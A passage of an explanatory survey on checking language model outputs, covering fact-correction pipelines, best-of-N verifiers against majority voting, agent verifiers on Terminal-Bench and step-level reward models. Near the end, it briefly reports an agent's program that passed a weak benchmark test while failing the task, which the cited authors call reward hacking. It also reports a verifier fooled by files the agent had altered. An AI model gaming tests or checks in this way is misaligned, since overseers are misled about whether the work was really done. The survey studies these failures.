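| PaLM's factual answers | EFEC | 35.4% | 48.3% | 16.0% |
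| PaLM's reasoning | RARR | 24.5% | 31.5% | 92.6% |
| PaLM's reasoning | EFEC | 24.5% | 51.7% | 6.0% |
| LaMDA's dialogue answers | RARR | 13.2% | 28.3% | 95.6% |
| LaMDA's dialogue answers | EFEC | 13.2% | 48.7% | 39.7% |

EFEC scored highest on support in every comparison, but often by cutting a passage to one sentence, partly because it was trained on single sentences. RARR kept the text largely intact, but more than half the sentences still lacked support afterwards, partly because it tends to keep claims for which it finds no evidence. Both systems fell well short of what is possible. When the researchers edited 30 of the factual passages by hand until the evidence supported everything, the edited passages still scored 88% on a combined measure of how well they preserved the original purpose and wording.

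The step that checks for disagreement improved the results. Without it, the system edited the passage for every piece of evidence, relevant or not. This changed more of the text, but on the factual answers, an automatic measure of support rose from 45.6% to only 50.6%, compared with 54.9% for the full system. In one case, the editor rewrote a sentence about starfish arriving on ocean currents to match evidence that mentioned ballast water as a common route for invasive marine species.

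In Chain-of-Verification, a model generates and answers questions about its own draft without any search. For biographies, Dhuliawala and colleagues added a step in which a separate prompt compares each answer with the draft and marks inconsistencies. Llama 65B's FActScore rose from 55.9% to 63.7% when the model answered the questions without seeing the draft, and to 71.4% with the added comparison, which also shortened the average biography from 16.6 facts to 12.3. Multiplying the scores by the fact counts gives roughly 9.3 correct and 7.3 wrong facts before, and 8.8 and 3.5 after, so the method removed about half the errors and about one in twenty correct facts.

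Results were worse for lists. On questions about people born in a given city, the most precise version cut wrong names from 2.95 to 0.68 per list, but correct names also fell, from 0.59 to 0.38. That is a loss of more than a third of the correct names, on questions that typically have about 600 right answers, though Dhuliawala and colleagues call it a relatively small reduction.

The method works because a model often gets a fact right when asked about it separately, even if it gets it wrong in a longer text. Most of the names in Llama's lists were wrong, but it answered about 70% of the individual checking questions correctly. Open questions worked better than yes/no questions on a harder set of lists (22% precision versus 19%), and examples from ChatGPT suggest that models tend to agree with whatever a yes/no question proposes. *Reducing Hallucinations in Large Language Models Through Integrated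 Self-Verification and Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) argues, however, that without outside data the method may confirm wrong answers, especially in specialised fields such as engineering.

Dhuliawala and colleagues also claim that Llama with their method beats PerplexityAI, 71.4% to 61.6%. Both scores come from an automatic rater that was more accurate for some generators than others. When Min and colleagues compared the same rater with human raters, the humans gave PerplexityAI 71.5%, almost ten points above its automatic score. On that evidence, the two systems seem about equal.

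### Checking summaries against their source

*Learning to Refine with Fine-Grained Natural Language Feedback* (Wadhwa, Zhao and colleagues, 2024) divides the correction of summaries among three models, a design called Detect, Critique, Refine. The detector, MiniCheck, is a small verifier that judges whether a document supports a sentence. If it flags nothing, the summary stays as it is. For each flagged sentence, a critic picks out the faulty words, explains the error and proposes a replacement. The refiner then rewrites the summary using all the criticism, with instructions to change as little as possible.

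The researchers tested the design on 267 short summaries of interviews from TofuEval and 272 longer summaries from UltraChat. They compared it with versions that omitted the detector, the critic or both. The table gives the average change on two scales. AlignScore, which comes from a small separate model, measures how well the document supports the summary, from 0 to 1. GPT-4 rates consistency from 1 to 5. The original summaries scored about 0.76 and 4.5 on TofuEval and about 0.70 and 4.5 on UltraChat, so GPT-4's ratings had little room to rise.

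| Critic and refiner | Method | AlignScore, TofuEval | GPT-4 rating, TofuEval | AlignScore, UltraChat | GPT-4 rating, UltraChat |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trained Llama 3 8B | Refine only | +0.05 | +0.20 | +0.02 | +0.08 |
| Trained Llama 3 8B | Critique, refine | +0.01 | +0.04 | 0.00 | +0.02 |
| Trained Llama 3 8B | Detect, refine | +0.05 | +0.19 | 0.00 | +0.08 |
| Trained Llama 3 8B | Detect, critique, refine | +0.08 | +0.33 | +0.06 | +0.04 |
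| GPT-4 | Refine only | +0.03 | +0.22 | +0.01 | +0.08 |
| GPT-4 | Critique, refine | +0.10 | +0.49 | +0.09 | +0.28 |
| GPT-4 | Detect, refine | +0.11 | +0.47 | +0.04 | +0.27 |
| GPT-4 | Detect, critique, refine | +0.10 | +0.53 | +0.07 | +0.21 |

When a separate detector, MiniCheck, chose the sentences, a Llama 3 8B critic identified 58% of the errors that human annotators had described in TofuEval. A critic that had to find errors as well as explain them identified 1%, because it learned to answer "no error" almost every time. This is partly a failure of training, since "no error" was an easy reply to learn.

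GPT-4 did not have this problem, and adding MiniCheck to it brought no clear gain. The GPT-4 critic identified 76% of the errors that annotators had marked when it worked alone, but 61% when it was restricted to the sentences MiniCheck flagged. When a verifier filters sentences for a better critic, the critic cannot catch the errors that the verifier misses.

MiniCheck flagged 64% of the faulty sentences in this set, and only 54% of its flags were right. The critic is prompted to explain the error in each flagged sentence, so nearly half the time it has to explain an error that isn't there. Even so, the false flags seem to do little damage. GPT-4 compared the original summaries with the trained Llama 3 models' versions on TofuEval and preferred the new version in 17% of cases and the original in 1%, with the rest tied. Trained Llama 2 7B models did worse on UltraChat, where the new version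 won 7% of comparisons and lost 9%.

Some of the judges are also part of the system they evaluate. Wadhwa and colleagues report that, with the Llama 3 models, the share of summaries MiniCheck rates as fully consistent rose by 22 percentage points on TofuEval and 24 on UltraChat. But the system also uses MiniCheck to detect errors, so part of that gain may come from wording that passes MiniCheck without being more accurate. GPT-4 wrote the training examples for the Llama models and graded its own rewrites. Gains measured with AlignScore, which had no part in the corrections, are smaller but fairly consistent.

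An untrained Llama 3 8B refiner raised the GPT-4 rating on TofuEval by 0.19 points when the critic only marked the faulty words, and by 0.39 when it also explained the problem and suggested a fix. General-purpose critics were much less useful. With criticism from SelFee 13B, an older feedback model, the same refiner's summaries were rated worse than the originals in 31% of cases and better in 12%. Such critics tended to flag missing details, even when prompted to check factual consistency.

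The experiment did not measure how much correct information the edits removed, but the changes in length give some indication. Among the summaries that changed, GPT-4's edits lengthened the TofuEval ones from an average of 53 words to 60 and shortened the UltraChat ones from 235 to 202. The trained Llama 3 models shortened both, from 53 to 51 and from 234 to 198. The UltraChat summaries therefore became 14% shorter with GPT-4 and 15% shorter with the Llama 3 models. Some of the removed text was presumably false, but the share is unknown.

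### Teaching the generator from the critiques

All these systems use extra computation on every answer, whereas Xie and colleagues moved the checking into training. Their critic, FENCE, is a version of Llama 3 8B that labels a claim as supported, contradicted or unverified and explains why. They trained it on explanations that a larger Llama model wrote for human-labelled claims, keeping only those whose verdict matched the human label. FENCE's accuracy on a collection of ten fact-checking sets, averaged over supported and unsupported claims, was 74.7%, compared with 66.4% for the original Llama 3 8B and 75.3% for GPT-4.

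To train a generator, the researchers had it write several biographies of each person, and FENCE checked every claim. For each failed claim, they asked the generator, without giving it any evidence, whether the claim was factual. If it answered "true" or "false", it replaced the claim with the correct fact, and if it answered "unknown", it deleted the claim. The deletions were meant to avoid training the generator on unfamiliar facts, which earlier work had linked to more made-up claims. FENCE then scored all the versions, and the researchers trained the generator to prefer the high-scoring ones.

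The reported gains for Llama 2 7B, 16.86% on FActScore and 17.64% on TruthfulQA, are in percentage points; the relative improvements are 44% and 45%. FActScore precision rose from 38.57% to 55.43% on 100 test prompts. On TruthfulQA, the share of answers that were both truthful and informative rose from 38.83% to 56.47%. Empty answers earn no credit on this TruthfulQA measure, so they alone can't explain the gain.

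Counting correct and wrong claims separately shows how FENCE and Chain-of-Verification affected coverage. The figures for Llama 65B's biographies are the estimates from above.

| Generator and task | Correct before | Correct after | Wrong before | Wrong after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 65B, Chain-of-Verification, biographies | 9.3 | 8.8 | 7.3 | 3.5 |
| Llama 65B, Chain-of-Verification, lists | 0.59 | 0.38 | 2.95 | 0.68 |
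| Llama 2 7B, trained with FENCE, biographies | 10.70 | 10.84 | 17.04 | 8.72 |
| Llama 3 8B, trained with FENCE, biographies | 17.83 | 20.40 | 17.16 | 10.79 |

Llama 2 produced almost no additional correct facts, and its precision rose because it made half as many errors. The averages also don't show that Llama 3, after training, wrote more about well-known people and less about obscure ones, and more often refused to write about obscure people at all. Precision rose in every group. Readers asking about a minor politician therefore get less text but a larger share of it is true, and whether that is a loss depends on the reader.

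The separate critic accounts for only part of the gain. In the simplest recipe, which trains Llama 3 on its own best answers, precision reached 52.5% when Llama 3 chose the answers and 56.3% when FENCE chose them. The full method reached 65.4%, so most of the improvement came from editing the answers and training on comparisons between them. FENCE also had the three search tools, which the self-rating Llama lacked, so even the gain from using FENCE to choose answers may come partly from better evidence.

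### Errors that pass from step to step

Each step of claim-level checking depends on the one before, and a later step rarely catches an earlier mistake. The step that splits a text into questions can miss parts of it. Gao and colleagues inspected 40 passages and found that the questions covered the whole text in just over 80% of them, leaving at least one part unchecked in the rest.

Splitting an answer into claims also separates claims that depend on each other. In one of Gao and colleagues' examples, a model reasoned that Homer Simpson has five fingers and so needs only one hand to count to five. The search showed that he has four. RARR corrected the number but left the conclusion unchanged, which made the passage contradict itself. This may help explain why, after RARR's edits, PaLM extracted correct short answers from the factual passages about 5% more often but did slightly worse at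 answering yes/no questions from the edited reasoning.

Retrieval errors can turn a true claim into a false one. A passage correctly stated that the series *In the Heat of the Night* aired on NBC from 1988 to 1992. The search found a page about watching it on MeTV, a channel that shows reruns, and RARR changed the network to MeTV but left the dates. The wording of the search query can also lead to evidence that supports an error. For a sentence claiming that California grows the most peaches, searching with the sentence itself found an article that supported it, while searching with the question of which state grows the most found a newer article that named South Carolina.

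Checkers sometimes mark a supported claim as unsupported because they look for evidence in the wrong place. Min and colleagues re-examined 30 claims in PerplexityAI's biographies that human checkers had marked unsupported. Three labels were wrong, typically because the fact did not appear on the person's own Wikipedia page. In one case, it appeared on the page of the newspaper where the person had worked. A system that deleted claims marked unsupported would have removed that claim, and its precision score would have risen.

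Errors can also go uncorrected because the critic misses them or because the refiner doesn't follow the critic's suggestions. With Llama 3 8B, Detect, Critique, Refine identified 58% of the errors that annotators had described in TofuEval summaries, and the refiner carried out 96% of the critic's suggestions in a hand-checked sample. If the refiner follows suggestions about these errors at the same rate, the system acts on about 56% of them. With Llama 2 7B, the critic identified errors equally well, but the refiner followed only 69% of the suggestions, which lowers the estimate to 40%.

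## Do verifiers help select correct solutions to reasoning problems?

Correcting a mistake in a maths solution is harder than correcting one date in a biography, because every later step may depend on the mistake. Researchers therefore often use best-of-N selection, in which a verifier chooses among several complete solutions.

### Training an outcome verifier

Cobbe, Kosaraju and colleagues (2021), in *Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems*, set the pattern at OpenAI with models from the GPT-3 family. They also created GSM8K, the set of school-level word problems, for this work. Their recipe has four steps:

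1. Train a generator on about 7,500 problems with human-written solutions.
2. Have the generator write 100 solutions to each of those problems, or about 750,000 in all.
3. Compare each final answer with the answer key and label the solution right or wrong.
4. Train a copy of the generator to predict the label from the problem and the solution. This copy is the verifier.

The generator is trained for only two passes through the data, because with longer training its solutions become too similar. The verifier's training labels depend only on whether a solution reaches the right number. Nobody has to grade the reasoning, but a solution that reaches the right number by faulty reasoning is also labeled correct. On a new problem, the generator writes 100 solutions, and the system returns the one the verifier rates most likely to be correct.

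With the full training set, a 6-billion-parameter generator and a verifier of the same size slightly outperformed a 175-billion-parameter model that was trained on the same problems and gave a single answer. OpenAI announced that its system scored 55% on problems where a small sample of 9- to 12-year-olds scored 60%. However, the small pair and the large model did not use equal computation, because the small generator wrote 100 solutions and the verifier read them all. If reading a solution takes as much computation as writing it, and computation is proportional to model size, the small pair used about seven times as much as the large model.

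With 100 solutions, Cobbe and colleagues got better results when the verifier's three to five highest-scoring solutions voted on the final answer than when they took only the highest-scoring one. A large generator with a small verifier did much better than a small generator with a large verifier. They suspect that the verifier often relied on rough signs of a bad solution instead of checking it thoroughly. Accuracy rose as the pool grew to 400 solutions and then fell, probably because a bigger pool is more likely to contain a wrong solution that the verifier scores highly.

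### Verifiers that reason before they judge

The OpenAI verifier produced a score without an explanation. A generative verifier writes out a check of the solution, then answers whether the solution is correct. Its score is the probability it assigns to "Yes". The written check varies between attempts, so a system can generate several checks of the same solution and average their scores.

In *When To Solve, When To Verify*, Singhi, Bansal and colleagues (2025) trained such verifiers with help from a stronger model, GPT-4o, which wrote checks of the generator's attempts using the reference solution. The researchers kept only the checks whose verdict matched the answer key, balanced the "Yes" and "No" cases, and trained a smaller model to write similar checks without the reference. Llama 3.1 8B needed up to 16 times as much computation to select solutions equally well when it was only prompted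 to verify as when it was trained this way.

With 32 checks of each solution, the trained Llama verifier matched majority voting while using a quarter as many solutions. Earlier work had also compared the two methods by number of solutions, keeping that number equal. Such comparisons understate the compute verification uses because they leave out the checks.

### Ten checked answers or twenty votes

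Singhi and colleagues instead measure cost in units of one solution. If the generator writes *S* solutions, the verifier writes *V* checks of each, and a check costs *λ* times as much as a solution, the total is

*S*(1 + *λV*)

For majority voting, *V* is zero, so the compute used is *S*. The trained verifiers could write checks up to twice as long as a solution, so *λ* was 2, and a solution with 32 checks took 65 units of compute. Verification therefore matched majority voting with a quarter as many solutions but used about 16 times as much compute.

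Suppose a check takes as much compute as a solution (*λ* = 1). Ten solutions with one check each then take 20 units of compute, which is enough to generate 20 solutions and take a majority vote instead. The table below assumes that every wrong solution to a problem gives the same wrong answer. The verifier accepts 90% of correct solutions, and the system returns one of the accepted solutions at random. A coin toss breaks ties in the vote.

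| Chance that one solution is right | Twenty votes | Ten checked, 30% of wrong solutions accepted | Ten checked, 60% of wrong solutions accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 99.8% | 92% | 86% |
| 60% | 81% | 82% | 69% |
| 40% | 19% | 67% | 50% |

Voting is very accurate on problems the generator usually gets right, but less accurate than a single answer on problems it usually gets wrong. The verifier does better when right answers are in the minority, but it ignores how often each answer appears, which is useful information on easier problems. The example understates how well voting works, because real wrong answers tend to differ from one another, and the right answer can then win with less than half the votes. It also undercounts the compute used for checking. If checks are twice as long as solutions, generating and checking the ten answers takes as much compute as generating 30 answers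 to vote on, so that is the fair comparison.

If the system combines the two methods by discarding the solutions the verifier rejects and taking a vote among the rest, the 82% in the middle row rises to about 96%. This assumes that the verifier's mistakes on different solutions are independent. A real verifier that misses an error in one solution will probably miss the same error in others, so 96% is a best case.

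### The budget at which verification starts to win

Singhi and colleagues ran the equal-compute comparison on real problems, including some from MATH, a set of high-school competition problems, and AIME, a harder competition. The same underlying model wrote the solutions and the checks, with up to 256 solutions per problem and 32 checks of each in the main experiments.

| Model | Test | Verifier | Computation needed to match majority voting | Best reported gain over majority voting | Computation for that gain |
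|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | MATH | Trained | 8× | 3.8% | 128× |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | MATH | Trained | 64× | 5.4% | 512× |
| Llama 3.1 8B | AIME 2024 | Trained on MATH | 16× | Nearly double | 256× |
| Llama 3.3 70B | MATH | Prompted | 4× | 1.7% | 64× |
| QwQ-32B | AIME 2025 | Prompted | 4× | 2.5% | 16× |

Majority voting outperformed verification at low compute budgets in every case. Verification overtook it only after voting had stopped improving, which for Llama 3.1 8B on MATH happened at around 128 solutions. By then, more solutions rarely change the most common answer, so extra compute is only worth spending on verification. With only ten or twenty solutions per problem, majority voting is probably the better choice.

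The pattern held for QwQ-32B, a reasoning model that already reconsiders its work before answering, although its break-even point came earlier. It also held outside maths, on science questions from GPQA Diamond, where Llama 3.3 70B needed 256 times as much computation to gain 2.5%.

Some of these gains are small in absolute terms. The MATH tests used 128 problems, so 3.8% is about five problems at most, and 1.7% is about two. The larger effects appear on hard problems, as the worked example would predict. On the hardest level of MATH, the trained Llama verifier achieved a relative improvement of up to 30% over voting. When verification is worthwhile, the number of solutions should still grow faster than the number of checks per solution. For a tenfold increase in compute, the curves that Singhi and colleagues fitted imply about 3.7 times as many solutions and 2.5 times as many checks of each.

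These break-even points apply only when the verifier is as large as the generator. Computation per word grows roughly in proportion to model size, so an 8-billion-parameter verifier checking a 70-billion-parameter generator would add only about 11% to the computation if its output were as long as the solution. Verification could then break even much earlier if the small verifier were accurate enough. The experiments did not test such a pair.

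### Filtering before the vote

In *Critic-CoT*, Zheng, Lou and colleagues (2025) used the combined method, training Llama 3 70B, a 2024 model, to write solutions and criticise them step by step. The training criticisms came first from GPT-4 Turbo and then mostly from Llama itself. The researchers kept a criticism of a wrong solution only if rewriting from the flagged step led to the right answer, and a criticism of a right solution only if it flagged nothing. The training labels therefore still depended on final answers, even though the critic judged individual steps.

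For each test problem, the system discards every solution in which the critic flags a step, then takes a majority vote among the rest. MATH500 is a 500-problem subset of MATH. StrategyQA contains yes/no questions that require several facts to answer, and AGIEval contains questions from standardised exams. For StrategyQA and AGIEval, the table gives results for the version of the model trained on MATH.

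| Test | Solutions | Single pass | Majority vote | Filtered vote |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 96 | 91.7% | 94.8% | 95.4% |
| MATH500 | 96 | 57.6% | 64.6% | 66.6% |
| MATH500 | 512 | 57.6% | 65.4% | 68.4% |
| StrategyQA | 96 | 78.0% | 78.3% | 79.7% |
| AGIEval | 96 | 59.8% | 61.0% | 61.2% |

On MATH500 with 96 solutions, the filtered vote scored nine points higher than a single pass, and voting alone accounted for seven of those points. If the filtered vote had been compared only with a single pass, all nine points would have seemed to come from the critic. On AGIEval, the version trained on GSM8K scored slightly lower with the filter than without it (60.3% against 60.7%).

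Zheng and colleagues compared the methods at equal numbers of solutions, but their MATH500 results allow a rough comparison at equal compute. A vote over 96 solutions, filtered using a critique of each, scored 66.6%, while a plain vote over 512 solutions scored 65.4%. By Singhi and colleagues' formula, the filtered vote used less compute unless a critique took more than four times as much as a solution. This fits the finding that verification does better than voting once voting accuracy has levelled off. However, the difference is only six problems, which chance could explain.

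Learning to criticise also made the model better at generating solutions. Its single-pass score on MATH500 rose 7.2 points, from 50.4% to 57.6%. This gain was larger than any from the filter, and it requires no extra computation when the model answers a question.

### Getting more from weak verifiers

A weak verifier gives verdicts that beat chance but are too unreliable to use alone. Several together may do better, because the others can outvote one verifier's mistake. *Agent-as-a-Verifier* (Sun, Chen and colleagues, 2026) mentions two systems built on this idea. Weaver combines the noisy signals of several verifiers, and BoN-MAV combines votes on different aspects of a solution.

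How much combining verifiers helps depends on whether they make different mistakes. *LLM-as-a-Verifier* (Kwok, Li and colleagues, 2026) used Gemini 2.5 Flash to compare successful and failed attempts at Terminal-Bench tasks, which a model carries out by typing commands into a computer. Using a single criterion, such as whether the output matched the expected format, it picked the successful attempt in 75.2% to 76.4% of pairs. Averaging its scores on three criteria raised this to 78.3%. Three verifiers that were each right 76% of the time and made mistakes independently would reach about 85% by majority vote. The scores on the three criteria came from the same model and the same record of each attempt, so they presumably reflected many of the same mistakes.

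Kwok and colleagues also get more information from each judgement. An ordinary model judge prints one score, and two good attempts often receive the same one. A judge that prints "5" for one attempt may have given that score a probability of 60% and "4" a probability of 40%, which averages to 4.6. Another attempt might also receive a printed "5" but average 4.55. The method compares these averages instead of the printed scores and requires no additional training.

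In one database task, Gemini 2.5 Flash compared a successful and a failed attempt 100 times. As an ordinary judge, it scored the two equally 88 times and preferred the successful one 12 times. If a coin toss had settled the ties, it would have been right about 56 times. Using the averages, it had no ties and was right 69 times on the same five-point scale and 77 times on a 20-point scale.

The main tests involve agents, models that use tools to work through a task in many steps. A majority vote is rarely possible because two correct programs seldom match line for line, so the natural baseline is the average success rate of a single attempt.

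| Benchmark | Generator | Attempts per task | Average single attempt | Attempt chosen by the verifier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Terminal-Bench V2 | GPT-5.5 | 5 | 83.1% | 86.5% |
| SWE-Bench Verified (software repairs) | Claude Opus 4.5, Gemini 3 Flash, MiniMax M2.5 | 3, one from each | 76.1% | 78.2% |
| MedAgentBench (medical records) | Claude Opus 4.8 | 5 | 70.2% | 73.3% |

On Terminal-Bench V2, which has 89 tasks, selection raised the number solved from about 74 to 77. A perfect selector would have reached 82. On SWE-Bench Verified, using Claude Opus 4.5 alone would have scored 76.8%, so selecting among three developers' models added seven tasks out of 500. Notably, though, Gemini 2.5 Flash improved on these generators despite being older than all of them.

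Gains are larger when there are more attempts to choose from and the generator is less reliable. On Terminal-Bench, single attempts succeeded 52.6% of the time. With 20 attempts per task, comparing every pair raised accuracy to 67.4%, and a tournament that made a fifth of those comparisons reached 65.8%.

These gains require many judgements from the verifier. By default, it scores each pair of attempts eight times on each of three criteria, and five attempts require at least five pairs, so each task takes at least 120 judgements. Kwok and colleagues compare their method with other verifiers at various budgets, but not with spending the same money on a better generator or a longer attempt.

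They also report large gains on two maths competitions, from 71.5% to 90.0% on AIME and from 52.0% to 73.3% on HMMT. These problems have short final answers, so a majority vote would have been easy to run, but the comparison does not include one. It also omits the name of the generator and the number of solutions. Given the MATH500 results above, a majority vote might account for much of the improvement.

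### Testing the work as well as reading it

The system that Sun and colleagues built inspects the result of an agent's work directly, whereas a verifier that only reads the agent's record has to assume that some of it is accurate. One model lists the claims in the attempt. Another turns the task description into a list of requirements without seeing the attempt, so that the attempt cannot weaken them. Other models propose tests, run them in a reconstructed copy of the agent's computer, and review whether the evidence is good enough. An ordinary program then combines the results into one of five verdicts, from "refuted" to "verified". A test that crashes or cannot run never counts in the attempt's favour.

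Sun and colleagues tested the system on Terminal-Bench 2.1, again with 89 tasks and five attempts at each. DeepSeek V4 Flash made the attempts and gpt-5.6-luna verified them. The system chose a successful attempt on 80 tasks. Kwok and colleagues' method chose one on 74 tasks with the same verifier, and on about 78 when DeepSeek V4 Flash checked its own work. The second comparison is fairer because Kwok and colleagues' method relies on probabilities that gpt-5.6-luna does not provide.

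Even the two-task lead is uncertain. When several attempts tied for first, Sun and colleagues counted the task as a success if any of them had passed, but a real user would have to pick one. They also did not report how often a random choice would succeed, though the number must be between 57 and 79 tasks given the make-up of the pools.

Checking one attempt took tens of minutes, while making one took about three minutes and cost two cents. Several new attempts would fit in the time needed to check one. Sun and colleagues list comparisons that use equal amounts of computation as future work.

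The system failed six tasks that a perfect selector would have solved. In two, it verified a failed attempt because its tests relied on files that the agent had altered. In two others, it rejected the only successful attempt because it read a requirement too literally. One rejected program used a standard Python module when the task had named three other packages. In the last two, it could not run the decisive test.

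The benchmark can also be wrong. One task was to write a fast program that finds a matrix's largest eigenvalue and its eigenvector, and the result had to satisfy a given condition. The verifier tried thousands of inputs and found a two-by-two matrix on which a passing program broke that condition. Terminal-Bench had tested correctness on only one random matrix of each size. Sun and colleagues call this reward hacking, meaning that the agent satisfied the test instead of the task. It could equally be an ordinary numerical bug that the agent failed to fix, even though one of its own tests had exposed a failure of this kind.

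The same system can also send its objections to the agent during a task, so that the agent revises its work instead of the system selecting among finished solutions. An agent using gpt-5.6-luna solved 73 of 87 Terminal-Bench tasks with this feedback and 63 without it. On CyberGym, a cybersecurity benchmark, it solved 45 of 50 tasks with feedback and 37 without. Each task ran once per condition, and runs with feedback took about ten times as long. The agent without feedback might also have solved more tasks if it had used that extra time for further attempts.

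### When no sampled answer is right

Best-of-N selection needs at least one right answer in the pool. If each solution has a chance *p* of being right, and solutions are independent, the chance that at least one of *N* is right is

1 − (1 − *p*)^*N*

Even a perfect verifier can select a correct solution only if the generator produces one. If the generator solves a problem once in a hundred tries, ten solutions have a 10% chance of including a correct one, and 100 solutions have a 63% chance. If the generator has no chance of solving the problem, generating more solutions doesn't help. A verifier that sometimes accepts wrong answers will fall short of this limit, often by more as the number of solutions grows.

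A verifier can improve selection only on tasks where some attempts succeed and others fail. In the Terminal-Bench 2.1 results, this was true of 36 of the 89 tasks. All five attempts succeeded on 50 tasks, and all five failed on the other three. As generators improve, all their attempts succeed on more tasks, so a verifier has fewer chances to help.

Pooling attempts from different systems can raise the limit on how often a verifier can select a correct solution. On Terminal-Bench V2, at least one of GPT-5.5's five attempts succeeded on 92.1% of tasks. When Kwok and colleagues pooled attempts from every system on the public leaderboard, at least one succeeded on 98.9% of tasks (88 of 89). The pool had many more attempts as well as more kinds of model, so variety alone does not explain the difference.

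## Can verifiers tell sound reasoning from a correct final answer?

In best-of-N selection, a verifier gets credit for choosing a solution with the right final answer, even if the reasoning behind it is wrong. Suppose a kite consists of two identical triangles, each with a base of 6 cm and a height of 4 cm, and a model has to find the kite's area. It writes:

1. Each triangle has a base of 6 cm and a height of 4 cm.
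2. The area of a triangle is base times height, so each triangle covers 6 × 4 = 24 cm².
3. The kite has the same area as one of its triangles, 24 cm².
4. The answer is 24.

Line 2 should halve the product, and line 3 should double the result. The two errors cancel, because the true area is 2 × 12 = 24 cm². An outcome verifier learns from final answers alone, so it would probably accept this solution. The same method would give the wrong area for a shape made of three such triangles.

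Flawed solutions with right answers are common on hard problems. In *ProcessBench* (Zheng, Zhang and colleagues, 2024), experts with doctoral-level training looked for the first wrong step in solutions by twelve Qwen and Llama models. Among solutions with the right final answer, they found an error in 3.5% on GSM8K, 18.8% on MATH, and, on two sets of olympiad-level problems, 32.2% on OlympiadBench and 51.8% on Omni-MATH. These figures are rough, since the experts counted missing justifications as errors and the researchers dropped about 30% of solutions, mostly because the experts could not agree.

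### How a process verifier learns to score steps

A process verifier, which judges each step, could reject the kite solution at line 2. To train one, researchers need labels for individual steps.

In *Let's Verify Step by Step*, Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues (2023) paid people to read solutions to MATH problems by a version of GPT-4 and mark each step as positive, negative or neutral. Neutral steps were valid but unhelpful or subtly misleading. The labellers stopped at the first negative step, which kept the labelling cost close to that of judging a whole solution and made the comparison with outcome training simpler. The resulting dataset, PRM800K, contains about 800,000 labels on 75,000 solutions. A verifier learns little from obvious mistakes, so the researchers mostly chose solutions that the current verifier rated highly but that ended in a wrong answer. Few of the labelled solutions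 therefore resembled the kite example.

A cheaper way to score steps is to sample continuations. A model finishes the solution many times from a given step, and the step's score is the share of attempts that reach the right answer. If six of eight do, the step scores 75%. The score therefore still depends on final answers. In the kite solution, a continuation from line 2 that correctly doubles the area reaches 48, which counts against the line. A continuation that repeats the mistake in line 3 reaches the correct answer, 24, and counts in the line's favour. Zheng and colleagues add that the labels depend on which model writes the continuations, so they may not suit another model's steps.

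To compare whole solutions, the system has to combine the step scores. Suppose the four lines of the kite solution score 95%, 30%, 40% and 90%. Multiplying them gives about 10%, an estimate of the chance that every step is right. Taking the lowest gives 30%. Multiplication slightly penalizes long solutions, since ten steps at 95% each give 60% and four give 81%. Lightman and colleagues found little difference between the two methods. When their verifier chose among 1,860 solutions to each of 500 MATH problems, it picked a correct answer 78.2% of the time with multiplication and 77.6% with the lowest score.

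### Training on steps or on answers

In the same experiment, the process verifier did better than an outcome verifier and majority voting at every number of solutions, and its lead grew as the number rose. The outcome verifier was only slightly better than voting. But the two verifiers had learned from different solutions, so the researchers ran a fairer comparison with smaller verifiers trained on the same solutions. They used the large process verifier instead of human labellers. One small verifier learned from the large verifier's labels for each step, another from its label for the whole solution, and a third from whether the final answer matched the answer key.

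The verifier trained on step labels, which show where an error occurs, did best at every amount of training data. Training on verdicts about whole solutions came second, ahead of training on whether the final answer matched the answer key. Lightman and colleagues attribute this second gap to solutions that reach the right answer by wrong reasoning, which the answer key marks as correct. Earlier work on school-level problems had found similar accuracy with and without step labels, but Lightman and colleagues think it used too few step labels to show a difference.

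All these comparisons measure how often the chosen solution ended in the right answer, not how often its reasoning was sound. The process verifier also missed plausible errors. In one problem, Alice and Bob each have a bag with one ball of each of five colours. Alice moves a random ball to Bob's bag, and Bob then moves a random ball to hers. The verifier accepted a step claiming that there were five ways for the bags to end up the same, one for each colour. There are actually ten, because Bob would have two balls of the colour he received, so the probability that the bags end up the same is 1/3 instead of 1/6.

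### Finding the first wrong step

ProcessBench directly tests whether models can judge reasoning. For each of 3,400 solutions, a model must name the earliest wrong step or report that there is none. The score is the harmonic mean of its accuracy on flawed solutions and on sound ones. This score is also called F1, but it doesn't measure word overlap. A model that is right on 60% of flawed solutions and 90% of sound ones scores 72%, and one that never reports an error scores zero.

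| Verifier | Method | GSM8K | MATH | OlympiadBench | Omni-MATH |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Math-Shepherd 7B | Trained on sampled continuations | 47.9 | 29.5 | 24.8 | 23.8 |
| Qwen2.5-Math 7B | Trained on PRM800K | 68.2 | 62.6 | 50.7 | 44.3 |
| GPT-4o | Prompted to criticise | 79.2 | 63.6 | 51.4 | 53.5 |
| QwQ-32B-Preview | Prompted, reasons at length | 88.0 | 78.7 | 57.8 | 61.3 |
| o1-mini | Prompted, reasons at length | 93.2 | 88.9 | 87.2 | 82.4 |

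Of these 2024 models, the one trained on human labels did much better than the one trained on sampled continuations, especially on hard problems, although the two also started from different base models. General models that reason at length before answering did even better, although they weren't trained as verifiers.

More recent results conflict on how much step labels matter. *Learning Process Rewards via Reasoning State Propagation* (2026) reports very low ProcessBench scores for a verifier trained on automatic labels, and the best overall score for one trained on many step labels. *Inducing Process Supervision from Outcome-Only Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a model rewarded only for correct verdicts on whole solutions, and reports that it also gets better at judging steps. The paper's proposed explanation is that a model that writes out its checks is more likely to reach the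 right verdict if it judges each step accurately.

A critic can also find the faulty step without understanding the mistake. *Self-Evolving Critique Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025) describes a critic that correctly flagged a step in a handshake-counting problem, but then changed the answer to 22 when it should have been 12. The study therefore credits a critic only if its correction also reaches the right answer.

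### Rewarding criticism that leads to a repair

Tang, Xiang and colleagues (2025), in *RefCritic*, trained a critic partly on whether its critiques led to successful repairs. They first trained Qwen2.5-14B to imitate about 10,000 critiques by a stronger model, all with correct verdicts. Its verdict accuracy on solutions to AIME 2025 problems rose from 51.8% to 80.6%, but revising the solutions with its critiques raised the generator's accuracy only from 14.4% to 15.0%. Some critiques reached the right verdict by shallow or faulty reasoning, and others located the error but gave no usable advice. If the test used an ordinary sample of the generator's solutions, a critic that rejected every solution would have been right about 86% of the time, more often than the trained critic's 80.6%.

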